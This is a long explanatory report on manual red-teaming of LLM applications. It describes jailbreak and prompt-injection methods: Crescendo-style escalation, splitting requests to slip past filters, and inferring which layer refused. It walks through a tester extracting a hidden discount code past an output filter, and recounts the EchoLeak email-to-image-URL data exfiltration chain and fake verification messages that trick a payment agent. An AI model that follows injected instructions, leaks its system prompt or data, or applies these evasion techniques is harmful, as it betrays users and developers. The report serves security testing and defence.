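# Human red-teaming of LLM applications with chained steps, new framings and public jailbreak toolkits

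## What an LLM application is and what red-teamers test

A large language model (LLM) is a program that continues a text one small piece (a token) at a time. An LLM application is a product that a developer builds around an LLM, such as a shop's customer assistant, a coding tool or an agent that sorts email. In human red-teaming, testers attack the application by hand to find its weaknesses. They write a message, study the response and use it to decide what to write next.

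Verma, Krishna and colleagues (2024), in *Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)*, trace the term "red team" to American military simulations of the 1960s, during the Cold War, in which a red team played the adversary and a blue team defended. Information security adopted the term for exercises with a clear objective and a definite target. Red-teaming of language models developed more loosely. For *Summon a Demon and Bind It*, Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023) interviewed 28 people who were attacking language models in the weeks after ChatGPT came out, when formal LLM red teams barely existed. Their job titles ranged from penetration tester and professor to artist and "inventory at a weed farm". Based on the interviews, the paper defines the activity as manual, non-malicious and limit-seeking, and finds that curiosity and fun drive much of it. Unlike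 a military red team, which imitates a particular enemy, these people mostly wanted to find the models' limits, and they needed only plain language to do so.

### One message through an application

Suppose an online lamp shop runs an assistant, and a customer asks to return a lampshade that arrived cracked. There are roughly six layers between that message and the reply, though real products leave some out and repeat others.

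An input filter checks the message first, using a word list or small classifier to block text that resembles an attack. Attackers can evade it by changing the spelling, script or language while keeping the meaning. A filter that checks one message at a time also misses a request spread over several innocent-looking messages. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C warns against lists of known bad phrases because there are endless ways to reword them. A longer list also starts to block harmless messages, such as a customer's complaint that the lamp nearly killed him.

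Next the application puts the message after a system prompt, the developer's standing instructions, which the customer normally does not see. The shop's system prompt might restrict the assistant to lamps and orders, cap goodwill vouchers at ten euros, and mention a sale that starts on Friday. A customer may get the assistant to repeat all of it. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, advise developers to treat the system prompt as potentially recoverable by outsiders, so it should not mention the sale.

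In the next step, retrieval, the application searches the shop's documents for passages related to the message and pastes them into the prompt. These might include the returns policy and two customer reviews of the same lamp. Anybody can write a review. If the search doesn't check who is asking, it may also fetch another customer's correspondence, and then the application leaks private data even if the model behaves well.

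The model receives the instructions, the policy, the reviews and the customer's message as one text. As David C explains, a language model only predicts the next token and has no internal boundary between commands and data, unlike a database engine. Developers train models to give instructions priority, and they mark the pasted passages as data. These measures make the model less likely to mistake data for instructions, but don't rule it out.

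To deal with the lampshade, the model needs the order, so it outputs a tool call, a structured request that the application's own code carries out. One call looks up the order and another creates a return label. The results go back into the model's text and may also contain words that a stranger wrote. Mistakes in tool calls can have effects outside the conversation. If the voucher cap exists only in the system prompt and no code checks it, one confused response can cost the shop money. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang consider the most dangerous pattern to be the "confused deputy", in which a user lends the application some authority and an attacker's text steers the model into using it for the attacker's goal.

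Last, an output filter inspects the reply. It can miss a forbidden answer in an unusual format, and if it inspects only the reply, it can't stop an earlier tool call from issuing a voucher.

### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

A jailbreak is a user input that gets the model to produce output its developer has forbidden. For example, the lamp shop forbids its assistant to write poetry. A customer says the lamp is a present and asks for a gift card message in fourteen rhyming lines, and the assistant writes a sonnet. Developers worry about jailbreaks that produce dangerous instructions or harassment, which can work the same way, by placing the request in a context where the model treats it as acceptable.

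Prompt injection is text that makes an application follow an attacker's instructions. It is direct when the attacker types it into the application. Suppose the shop has a form that summarizes each complaint in one line for the staff. Instead of a complaint, someone enters an instruction to write a limerick about lampshades, and the staff receive a limerick. Prompt injection is indirect when the text arrives in a document, a web page or a tool result. David C gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs. Without needing access to the system, a candidate hides an instruction in their CV to approve it for interview, and the model follows it.

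Researchers distinguish jailbreaks from injections in different ways. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) defines a jailbreak as the user acting against the model's designer, and an injection as an outsider acting against the user. By that definition the limerick hardly counts as an injection, since the user typed it. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang define an injection as any attacker-controlled content that the application treats as instructions, so a jailbreak can be one result of an injection. This report uses the wider definition.

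OWASP, a non-profit foundation that publishes lists of security risks, again ranked prompt injection first in its August 2026 list for LLM applications. But prompt injection would not make the top ten on recorded incidents alone, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026). OWASP attributes this to teams defending heavily against injection, so that few clear-cut cases reach a public database. That may well be right, but the count would also be low if practitioners overrated the risk.

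### Why a test of the bare model says little about the product

A model's published safety scores often come from tests of the model alone, so a developer who relies only on them may think the product is safer or less safe than it is.

Filters can make an LLM application safer than the model it runs on. In *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran ten published jailbreak methods on 417 harmful prompts, then checked what a range of filters would have stopped. Against Mistral-7B, a small open model, the most successful method worked on 99% of the prompts without a filter. Averaged over the filters, only 4% of that method's prompts got past both the input and output checks. Jailbreak methods typically target the model and ignore filters, so the 4% applies to attackers who aren't yet trying to evade the filters.

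Controls outside the model can stop an attack even when the model follows the injected instructions. *The Same Zero* (2026), a study of agents that use tools, includes a configuration in which the structure around the model provides the protection. It reports that the model complied with about 32% of the injected instructions in that configuration, but no attack reached its goal. The test was small, with 30 malicious tasks for each of two models.

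The system prompt can also make an application easier to attack. Litvak's *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (2026) tested 11 models as email agents under ten system prompts. GPT-4o-mini let through under 1% of phishing emails with a prompt that put security first and 97% with one that stressed efficiency. Litvak then wrote prompts that told the models to compare the sender's domain with the link's domain. These worked very well until the attacker registered one domain and used it for both, which cut detection by up to half. The emails were synthetic and were designed to fool people rather than inject instructions, so the percentages do not carry over to jailbreaks. But testing GPT-4o-mini by itself would not have found the matching-domain weakness, because the developer's instructions created it.

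Test results also depend on where the attack enters. In *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models by placing the same malicious text either in a tool's output or in the description that tells the model what the tool is for. In 35 of the 78 possible pairs of models, the safer model became the less safe one. Gemini-3-Flash went from failing in 8.8% of test episodes to failing in 74.6%, while GPT-4.1 went from 54.9% to 6.8%. Most models moved much less. Testing tool outputs alone understated a model's worse failure rate by 9.1 percentage points on average but by only 1.4 at the median, so a few models account for most of the gap, and a tester cannot tell beforehand whether the product uses one of them.

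The agent software around the model also affects how often attacks succeed and which routes work best. *ClawSafety* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 in two agent frameworks, and attacks succeeded in 40.0% of cases in OpenClaw and 48.6% in Nanobot. The most effective attack route was email in Nanobot and, in OpenClaw, the skill files that extend the agent.

Red-teamers have to attack the lamp shop's assistant itself to find out whether it is safe. Tests of the model alone are still useful, and *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) treats work on the model and work on the whole system as complementary, with the results of each used to set priorities for the other.

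### What the attacker can see, and how to count successes

Nasr and colleagues distinguish three levels of access. An attacker with the model's full weights can compute how a change to the input would shift the output, and use an algorithm to search for a good change. An attacker who gets output probabilities can learn how close a failed attempt came. An attacker with only chat access sees just the generated text. The lamp shop's customers have this third level of access, through the application's input box, which Verma and colleagues call the widest attack surface because anyone can use it. Chat-only access rules out some well-known algorithms, at least in their direct form. One is GCG, which needs the weights and takes 500 steps of 512 queries each to tune a 20-token suffix.

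However, an attacker with only chat access can also act outside the chat. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang describe someone who starts as an ordinary user, plants text on a public web page, waits for the application to retrieve it, and uses the resulting behaviour to gain more access.

The usual measure of all this is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attacks that a judge, human or machine, scores as successful. It sounds simpler than it is. Take ten goals and try each 20 times, and suppose that every goal yields exactly once. The ASR is 5% if it counts attempts and 100% if it counts goals. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out that published figures mix the two. If a single attempt succeeds with probability $p$, and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in $K$ attempts is

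$$1-(1-p)^K,$$

so that a request which works one time in a hundred works at least once in 392 tries with probability 0.98. They picked 392 because one published method drew that many responses per goal, kept the best, and then claimed victory over a rival that had a single response per goal.

An earlier comparison of 17 jailbreak methods had reported that plain requests succeeded on 31% of goals against Llama 2 7B Chat with one try each. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same requests 50 times, at a setting that makes responses more varied, and reached 83%. The best jailbreak in the earlier comparison had scored 88%, though the judges were not identical, so the 83% and 88% figures are only roughly comparable. Persistence alone accounts for much of the success that seems to come from ingenuity, which matters when a human tester reports a success on the fortieth attempt.

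The judge also makes errors. If attacks succeed half the time on each of two systems, and the judge labels 80% of the responses from each correctly, the measured ASR can still be 60% for one and 46% for the other. This happens when the judge more often mislabels failed attacks as successes on the first system and successful attacks as failures on the second.

### Prepared attacks and attacks that adapt

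An automated suite is a program that sends many attacks and scores the responses without human direction. In *Building Safe GenAI Applications*, Purpura, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) list its parts as a source of attack prompts, the target, an evaluator (a keyword list, a trained classifier or another language model), and the metrics. The simplest version uses static attacks, which are prompts written in advance, and sends each one once, unchanged, from a public collection. Static attacks take few resources to run and are repeatable, so they suit checking whether a vulnerability fixed last month is still fixed. Verma and colleagues compare ordinary evaluation to running the existing tests on a piece of software, and red-teaming to discovering bugs and writing new tests for them. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) turns this into a procedure in which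 testers or programs explore, and a selection of the successful attacks is added to the suite.

An adaptive attack changes according to how the target responds. Nasr and colleagues describe it as a loop that proposes candidate attacks, scores them, selects the best and updates how it proposes more. They tested it on two defences against prompt injection, Spotlighting, which uses special markers to separate trusted text from untrusted text, and Prompt Sandwiching, which repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Static attacks from a standard benchmark had succeeded in as few as 1% of cases, while the adaptive attack succeeded in more than 95% against both defences. One attack beat Prompt Sandwiching by presenting the malicious task as a step the application had to complete before it could do what the user wanted, so repeating the user's request didn't counter it.

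A program found that trick by having a language model propose variations and keeping those that scored well, though a person could have thought of it too. Adaptability alone therefore doesn't distinguish human testers from automated suites. Human testers easily outperform a static list, so they should be compared with adaptive programs to see what they add by chaining steps, inventing framings and following up on responses.

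## How a tester follows the model's responses

The loop that Nasr and colleagues describe (propose, score, select, update) applies to a person typing into a chat window as well as to a program. A suite of static attacks includes only the first two steps.

The tester writes a new message or edits an old one, and can use anything in the model's last response. If the lamp shop's assistant mentions that trade customers get different terms, the tester can pose as a trade customer in the next message.

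The person then scores the response by reading it, which gives them much more information than a pass or a fail. Nasr and colleagues found that their own search program needed more than a yes or no on whether the attack reached its goal. With that score alone, the program couldn't measure progress, and the search became more or less random. So they gave the attacking model the target's actual output, along with a score from 1 to 10 from a second model. A human tester already has the output. Suppose the lamp shop's assistant declines to give a discount because the sale hasn't started yet. A yes-or-no score would record only a failure, although the tester has learned that there will be a sale.

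A program usually keeps the attempts with the highest scores, so it depends on a good scoring method. One attacking model in the same study had to make its target print a certain phrase. It learned to repeat a string many times, because language models tend to echo repetition, and this raised its scores without showing anything about the defence. A person who reads the attempts can discard that one, and can also keep a failed attempt because something in the response was odd.

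Finally, the tester updates a guess about how the application works. For example, a tester who believes that ordinary code checks the voucher cap has little reason to keep inventing stories to persuade the model to exceed it.

### Which layer responded

A tester has reason to care whether a refusal came from the model or from a filter, because a technique that gets around the model's refusals may not work against a filter.

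Developers can often look up which layer refused a request. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* lists three kinds of refusal for applications built on its Claude models. The model may decline in ordinary text, a classifier may stop the response partway and mark it as a refusal, or a check on the input may return an error. Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* describes a similar system on Azure, which returns an error for a blocked prompt and marks filtered output. A tester with the application's logs can read these signals directly, but a tester with only chat access has to infer the layer from the refusal's wording and from how the response changes when one detail of the message is changed.

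**A refusal in the model's own words** usually mentions details of the request and is worded differently each time. It probably comes from the model, following either its training or the system prompt. To find out which, the tester can request something harmless that only this developer would forbid, such as a poem from the lamp shop's assistant. If the assistant declines that too, the system prompt is probably responsible. In that case, it makes sense to keep the original request and change its context.

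**A boilerplate block**, worded the same whatever the topic, suggests a filter. The tester should then send a harmless message containing the word that might have triggered it. If the application blocks that too, an input filter is probably reacting to the word. If not, the tester can ask a harmless question whose answer would contain the word, to see whether an output filter reacts.

Stock wording doesn't prove that a filter acted, though. On Microsoft's support forum, Yoshioka (2025) reported getting a standard "cannot assist" sentence with the content filters switched off, and a moderator replied that the model itself was probably refusing. Conversely, a tester may mistake a classifier refusal for the model's own if the developer has written a good, friendly message for it, as Anthropic advises.

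A classifier's refusal can also affect later messages. According to Anthropic, refusals continue until the application removes or rephrases the offending turn or clears the conversation. Until then, a tester who carries on in the same chat will see harmless questions refused and may think the model has become suspicious. Anthropic also recommends passing refused requests to another Claude model. The tester may then get an answer from a different model than the one that answered the previous message, and the screen may not show the change.

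**Partial compliance** means that the model gives some of what the tester asked for, or gives it with warnings and gaps. Usually the request is close to the limit of what the model will answer. The tester can then ask for the missing part alone to learn whether the model is withholding it or just kept the answer short. If the text breaks off mid-sentence, a filter is the more likely cause. On Azure, a streamed answer keeps appearing until the filter detects something, so the user may see the start of a response before the filter stops it.

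**A leaked hint** is a detail that the tester didn't supply, such as the sale. It may come from the system prompt or a retrieved document, or the model may have made it up. A tester can check quickly by asking for the detail again in a new conversation, without revealing it, because an invented detail will often change. Some of the people Inie and colleagues interviewed used a stricter method. They ran a model with a system prompt they had written themselves and put a known secret in it, so that they could tell a real leak from an invention.

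**A tool call that starts and stops** shows that the model was willing to act but something later prevented it. The tool may have rejected the call, a permission check may have failed, or the model may have filled in a field wrongly. In *LLMail-Inject* (2025), a public contest built around a simulated email assistant, an attack succeeded only if the assistant retrieved the attacker's email, the email got past the defences, and the assistant then called a tool correctly. An email that the assistant never retrieved needs a different subject line or different content, and cleverer instructions won't help. A malformed call needs clearer details. In the competition that Nasr and colleagues ran, entrants could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls as they happened. Customers seldom see that much, so a tester without logs may have only a "checking your booking" notice to go on.

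### Eight messages to a travel assistant

Suppose a ferry company has a travel assistant with a discount code in its system prompt. The assistant may give the code only to passengers whose crossing the company has cancelled. A tester who works for the company and has chat access tries to get the code without qualifying for it. The log describes each message without giving its text.

| | Probe | Response | Hypothesis | Decision |
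| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Ask for a discount code. | The assistant declines in its own words and adds that codes are for cancelled crossings. | The model refused. Its instructions mention a code and a condition. | Follow the hint. |
| 2 | Report a cancelled crossing, with an invented booking number. | A "checking your booking" notice appears, then a reply that no such booking exists. | A tool looks up bookings, so a story alone won't work. | Stop claiming a cancellation. |
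| 3 | Claim to be a colleague who needs the code for a poster. Try this in three new conversations. | Three refusals, each worded differently. | Claiming a job at the company makes little difference. | Dead end. Drop it. |
| 4 | Ask what kind of code it is, without asking for the code. | The assistant says it is a season followed by a number. | The model guards the code but not facts about it. | Ask for more facts. |
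| 5 | Ask which season and which number. | Half a sentence appears, then a stock apology replaces it. | The model was answering and an output filter stopped it. | Test the filter explanation. |
| 6 | Ask about luggage in the same conversation. | The same stock apology. | Either this conversation is stuck or the service is down. | Try elsewhere. |
| 7 | Ask about luggage in a new conversation. | A normal answer. | The service works, and the old conversation was stuck. | Continue here and avoid the code's exact spelling. |
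| 8 | Ask for the code's season and number, with the number in words. | "Autumn" and "fifteen". | The filter looks for the exact code. | Try AUTUMN15 at the checkout. |

An automated suite that looks for the code in each reply would count all eight messages as failed attacks, including the last. Message 5 was in a sense a success for the defence, but the tester also learned from it that the model had been about to answer, and used that to write message 8.

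Messages 6 and 7 are routine but necessary. Without them, the tester might have assumed that the model refused the luggage question because the earlier messages had made it more likely to refuse, and spent an hour trying to reverse that. Trying the code at checkout matters too, because after a conversation about seasons and numbers the model could easily produce a plausible code that doesn't exist. A discount on the fare would confirm that AUTUMN15 is a real leak.

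### How testers describe their own thinking

Real sessions are rarely as orderly as this log. The best account of what testers do is still the interview study by Inie and colleagues. In December 2022 and January 2023, they approached the people most active in online discussions of jailbreaking and asked each one to suggest others. They didn't explain the study's aims at the start, and they asked participants to share their screens and attack a model live while thinking aloud. The interviews produced 1,603 minutes of video.

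The researchers used grounded theory, which means they built their categories from the interviews instead of testing an existing hypothesis. They attached 265 tags to more than 2,000 passages, grouped the tags and stopped recruiting once new interviews added little. The interviews are good evidence of how people work but weak evidence of how common each habit is, as the researchers acknowledge. The sample leans towards men and towards people who post their jailbreaks publicly. One interviewee also joined the team to help analyse the data, which added expertise but made the analysis somewhat less independent.

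The study defines red-teaming as manual, non-malicious and limit-seeking, and also as a team effort that takes an "alchemist mindset". Even strangers work as a team, because they constantly borrow and modify each other's prompts. The alchemist mindset is a willingness to mix things and see what happens without knowing why. Participants compared their work to spellcasting and scrying. One objected to the word "toolbox", because people know what a tool does, and preferred to describe a pile of powders and potions with unknown contents.

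The participant who most liked the magic vocabulary said that it kept people honest by stopping them from believing their own theories about the models. Inie is more ambivalent. In an interview with Dolan (2025) in *LLM red teamers*, she calls the magic talk a way of describing gaps in understanding, which she would like researchers to fill, and says that it was more common among senior interviewees.

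The participants relied on experience rather than theory. One described the skill as making "snap judgments about what techniques will work". Most attacks took between 15 minutes and an afternoon, and people worked out their plans while attacking. Inie and colleagues call this "reflection-in-action", the philosopher Donald Schön's term for a process in which a single move explores the situation, tries to change it and tests a hunch. Message 4 in the ferry log is an example, since it might have got the code and also tested whether the model would talk about the code.

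Most participants kept no orderly record of their prompts or outputs, though many thought they should. One had notes in "kind of a jumbled mess". This does little harm in a hobby, but a tester who doesn't record failures will struggle to tell later whether a success was just luck.

Many of the attacks demonstrated in the interviews had stopped working on the most popular models by the time the paper appeared. Inie told Dolan that exact wording seldom transfers between models, but that the general strategies (the paper catalogues 12) had held up well. One participant, after seeing the classic version of prompt injection fail against an Anthropic model, wondered whether the technique had both emerged and become obsolete in 2022. OWASP still ranked prompt injection first in 2026, so probably only a particular wording had stopped working.

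A tester of the ferry assistant also has more layers to tell apart than someone attacking ChatGPT in its first weeks did. Anthropic says its mid-response classifier refusals began with the Claude 4 models, which came out more than two years after the interviews.

Red-teaming has since become a job and a research field. *Organization Matters* (2025) reports what red-teamers in companies and universities said about how their organisations protected them from stress. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues interviewed 22 people who create or reuse red-teaming datasets. Twenty of them saw the work as a search through an enormous space of possible prompts, and they cared about success rates, coverage and variety. Nineteen worked on single-turn prompts, which leave no room for a follow-up. The interviewees were mostly PhD students building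 datasets, not successors to the 2022 hobbyists, so the contrast between the two groups doesn't show that testers in general have stopped following up. The focus on single-turn prompts does suggest that public datasets contain few examples of what happened in messages 4 to 8.

### Mistaking luck for a cause

The loop only works if the tester interprets each response correctly, but a language model can respond differently to the same message. Suppose a request succeeds 30% of the time however the tester words it. If the tester tries two wordings, there is a 21% chance (0.7 × 0.3) that the model will refuse the first and answer the second. The second wording will then seem to have worked better, even though the wording made no difference.

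To measure how much responses vary, Larsen (2025, *The Instability of Safety*) sent 876 harmful requests to four small open models, 20 times each, at four temperatures (the temperature sets how random the choice of each token is). A judge model labelled every response as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18–28% of the requests received more than one label. Even at temperature zero, which should remove the randomness, 5–12% did.

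For Llama 3.1 8B, a single response matched the majority label 92.5% of the time, largely because the model consistently refused most of these requests. The unstable requests, those where fewer than 16 of the 20 responses agreed, were the ones it sometimes complied with. They made up 89% of the copyright-related requests and none of the self-harm requests. A tester soon moves from requests the model always refuses to borderline ones, where a single response is least reliable.

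Larsen used plain requests and models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, so the percentages may not hold for larger models or for jailbreaks. Some of the variation also came from the judge. At temperature zero, Qwen 2.5 gave five identical responses to each of 154 requests, but for 9 of those requests the judge didn't label all five alike. Human testers can be inconsistent too, especially when they judge partial compliance or work late in the day.

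The application also adds variation. If Azure's content filter is down or too slow, Microsoft lets the request complete unfiltered and records an error that the application's developer can check. A tester who can't see that record may try a new wording at that time and wrongly conclude that the wording got past the filter.

If message B works where message A failed, the tester should repeat both several times in new conversations, preferably alternating between them, and B should differ from A in only one way. Repeated failures can also be due to chance. If the poster story in message 3 worked 30% of the time, all three tries would still have failed with a probability of 0.7³, or 34%. The tester reasonably dropped it to save time, but shouldn't record in the log that the assistant resists people who claim to be staff.

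A success rate can still be misread. A participant in the study by Inie and colleagues complained about people who regenerate a response 100 times, get 12 toxic ones and announce that the model is 12% toxic. The 12% applies only to that prompt, which someone picked because it looked likely to work.

Snap judgments are safer when a tester is choosing what to try next than when they are working out why something worked. A wrong guess about what to try wastes a message or two, but a wrong explanation can misdirect the rest of the session, and the developer may end up fixing the wrong layer.

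## Chaining steps across a conversation and an application

The tester of the ferry assistant needed what messages 1, 4 and 5 had revealed to write message 8. Chaining means linking steps so that each one uses what the previous one obtained. In a conversation chain, the steps are messages to the model that each look harmless and build on the previous reply. In an application chain, the steps exploit weaknesses in different layers, such as retrieval, a tool and the screen that displays the reply, and the attack needs all of them.

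### Chains in a conversation

Suppose a tester wants a poem from the lamp shop's assistant, whose developer forbids poetry, and a direct request fails. The tester can escalate gradually without mentioning a poem, first asking what people usually write on a card that goes with a lamp, then asking for a few phrases about light, then for those phrases on separate lines, and finally for line endings that rhyme. The last two requests also get the model to extend its own earlier text. The tester could instead split the task, asking for a sentence that ends in "bright" in one conversation and one that ends in "night" in another, and join them afterwards. An output filter for poems would find nothing in either reply.

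Russinovich, Salem and Eldan (2024), at Microsoft, described Crescendo, the best-known form of escalation, in *Great, Now Write an Article About That*. The attacker opens with a general question about the topic, then refers back to the model's replies and asks for slightly more each time. They first did this by hand against the main chat services, with up to four attempts per task, and succeeded on nearly every task. When a model refused, they edited the question and resent it, or started a new chat if the interface didn't allow editing. They later wrote a program that uses GPT-4 to generate the questions.

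They also tested which steps mattered in a three-message chain that led Llama 2 70B to write a paragraph containing a swear word. The first message asked for a short history of English profanity, the second for a history of one word, and the third for a paragraph using "it". They estimated the model's compliance from the probability that its reply would start with "Sure" rather than "I", as in "I cannot". With all three messages, the estimate was 99.9%. Without the first, it was 17.3%. When the last message named the word instead of saying "it", the estimate fell below 1%. This is one chain on one old model, and a reply that starts with "Sure" may still turn into a refusal. But the comparison changes only one message at a time, and it suggests that testers do better when the forbidden part appears in the model's text rather than their own.

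Escalation only works if the application keeps the conversation history. Purpura and colleagues point out that models with little or no history are more resistant to Crescendo. A tester can't escalate through a form that handles each question separately, but could still split a task between several submissions.

Skilled human testers usually take several turns. *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han et al., 2024) reports that 91.6% of its red-teamers' successful attacks on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, needed more than one turn. For questions about biology knowledge that developers had tried to remove from a model, the share was 85.7%. The red-teamers could use as many turns as they liked, and nobody checked how many of the same goals a single message would have achieved, so the figures show how these red-teamers worked but not whether they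 needed several turns.

### Chains across an application's layers

Suppose somebody posts a lamp review containing an instruction to email a voucher to a certain address. The review does no harm by itself, but when another customer asks about the lamp, the assistant retrieves the review and follows the instruction. The voucher tool issues a voucher because the assistant requested one, and the email tool sends it because it accepts any address. Fixing any one of these weaknesses would stop the attack, but a tester who examined the layers separately might have rated each one as minor.

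EchoLeak was a real chain of this kind in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions using their company's emails and files. Researchers at the security company Aim Security found it and reported it to Microsoft in January 2025. As Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, describe it, the attacker only had to send an employee an email:

1. The email got past a classifier for prompt injections because it read like an ordinary business request to a person.
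2. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, Copilot retrieved the email along with confidential material.
3. Copilot followed the email's instructions and put confidential details into the web address of an image in its reply. A filter that removed outside links didn't recognise the format.
4. The employee's software loaded the image automatically, which sent the details out. A rule against contacting unknown sites should have stopped this, but it allowed a Microsoft service that would pass the request on.

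The employee didn't have to click anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, before the details came out in June, and reported no known attacks on customers. Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, and the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026).

*Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier chain in the same product. That chain, which Microsoft fixed in July 2024, also began with an email but ended with a link that the user had to click. Before they found the automatic image, the Aim researchers also had a version that needed a click. They could keep the steps that already worked and look for a last step that didn't need one.

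An application chain can succeed without the tester noticing. Shadowleak, a similar attack that OpenAI fixed in 2025, made ChatGPT's Deep Research agent send stolen data from its own servers. *Compositional Threat Analysis* notes that the user's browser and the company's monitoring might show no trace of the request. A tester who checked only those would wrongly record the attack as failed.

### Why chains get past defences

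One reason is that developers have mostly trained and tested refusals on short exchanges. Russinovich and colleagues wrote in 2024 that every current benchmark consisted of single-turn attacks. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025) shows a possible result. It used an automated Crescendo attack on a model with "circuit breakers", a defence that disrupts the model's internal processing when harmful output begins. A judge model scored 54.2% of the attacks as successes, although the researchers found that it didn't always apply their definition of success. Developers have started to address this. Anthropic's assessment of Claude Opus 5, for example, includes both single-turn and multi-turn tests.

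Chaining also works because some filters check only one message at a time, as *TRACE* (2026) argues. A request for rhyming line endings looks harmless to a filter that can't see the three messages before it. Attackers can also split up a request within a single message. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes attackers at Anthropic's red-teaming exercises who scattered the pieces of a question through a harmless-looking computer program and had the model reassemble them. Such attacks can make the model less capable. Two that split up the request and disguised the answer reduced Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a set of hard science questions from 74.2% to 32.3% and 49%. A tester who gets an answer this way should therefore check whether it is any good.

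Layers also act on each other's output without checking it. In the voucher example, the email tool sends the assistant's message without any check on the reason for it. *APort Vault* (Uchibeke, 2026) describes a public contest in which people tried to make a simulated bank's payment agent send money to forbidden recipients. In 103 attempts, the attacker's message included a fake tool result saying that the recipient had passed verification. When Uchibeke replayed these attempts against 14 current models, the models made 111 forbidden payments after receiving the attacker's full sequence of messages, but only one after receiving just the last message. The trick works without challenging the rule about recipients, because the model treats the check as already done.

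### Retrying one step or starting again

Suppose a chain has four steps that each succeed 70% of the time. The tester can run it once, restart from the beginning after every failure, or retry from the last successful step.

| Method | Chance of success | Most step attempts | Average step attempts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One run | $0.7^4$ = 24% | 4 | 2.5 |
| Up to five full runs | $1-(1-0.7^4)^5$ = 75% | 20 | 7.9 |
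| Up to five tries at each step | $(1-0.3^5)^4$ = 99% | 20 | 5.7 |

A tester who keeps their progress is more likely to succeed than one who starts over, and needs fewer attempts on average, because they don't have to repeat steps one to three after failing at step four.

The calculation assumes that each attempt at a step has a 70% chance of success, whatever happened before. But a refusal that stays in the conversation may make the next refusal more likely. The program by Russinovich and colleagues therefore deletes a refused question from the target's history but keeps it in its own notes to avoid repeating it. It can do this ten times, after which it has to continue with the refusal left in the history.

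A failed step may also be impossible rather than unlucky. If "70%" means that seven steps in ten always work and the other three never do, all three methods succeed 24% of the time and retrying is useless. Real targets seem to fall between this extreme and pure chance. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) sent many random variations of its attacks and found that some goals were reached on nearly every attempt, while a large share weren't reached once in 100 attempts. After a few failures at one step, a tester should probably change the step.

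Wei, Lee and Erichson (2026), in *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons*, ran automated five-turn attacks on six models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, and tested several ways to continue each failed attack for five more turns. With the X-Teaming attack method, continuing from the end of the failed conversation raised the ASR, counted over goals, by 8.8 percentage points on average. Returning to the highest-scoring turn raised it by 10.5 points. Returning to that turn and also dropping unneeded earlier messages raised it by 17.4 points. With a second method, ActorBreaker, the gains were 14.2, 14.2 and 19.2 points.

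Going back helped only a little by itself, and clearing out old messages helped more. To find which messages they could drop, Wei and colleagues sent only the last few in a new conversation and checked whether the model's reply scored as high as before. These checks took extra queries, so the method doesn't save any. A human tester can do much the same by opening a new chat, resending the last two or three messages that led to the best reply, and continuing from there if they still work.

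### Whether many turns are just many tries

A ten-message conversation may succeed more often than a single message only because it gives the attacker ten chances. If each message has a 5% chance of success and nothing carries over from one message to the next, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is $1-(1-0.05)^{10}$, or about 40%.

Some of the published evidence for multi-turn attacks doesn't rule out the possibility that they succeed more often because they get more tries. *AutoAdv* (2025) reports that its attacks succeeded 86% of the time over five turns and 35% of the time with one, and credits the attacker's ability to adapt and steer the conversation gradually. But if each single-turn try has a 35% chance of success, at least one of five independent tries would succeed 88% of the time. Crescendo's results also depend on how many runs each goal gets. Against GPT-4, the automated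 version succeeded in 56.2% of runs on average, but it succeeded at least once in ten runs on 98% of goals.

However, with an average success rate of 35% per try, five tries could succeed on at most 88% of goals. If goals differ in difficulty, repeated tries achieve less, because many are spent on goals that the attack can never achieve. In the extreme case, where the attack always works on 35% of goals and never on the rest, five tries still succeed on only 35%. The shortfall can be large. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, strong prompt injections got through that model's defences 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. Independent attempts would have given 38% with ten and 99% with 100. So the AutoAdv figures don't show whether turns add almost nothing or a great deal. Researchers would have to give both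 kinds of attack the same budget to find out.

Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MT-JailBench*, did part of this by comparing five multi-turn attacks under equal limits. The attacks could originally use up to 50 exchanges, restart, and switch strategy, but the researchers cut this to ten exchanges with no restarts. X-Teaming's ASR over goals against GPT-5 fell from 56.6% to 31.8%, and ActorBreaker's against GPT-4o fell from 64.8% to 30.8%, which means that much of their success had come from extra searching. Crescendo's ASR changed by at most five points on any of the four models tested. The study has no single-turn attack for comparison, but when the researchers replaced Crescendo's way of writing messages with those of the other attacks, its success fell substantially. Crescendo and X-Teaming, the two strongest attacks under equal limits, also write each message after reading the last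 reply, while the other three plan their messages in advance. These results suggest that the replies help an attack in ways beyond giving it another try.

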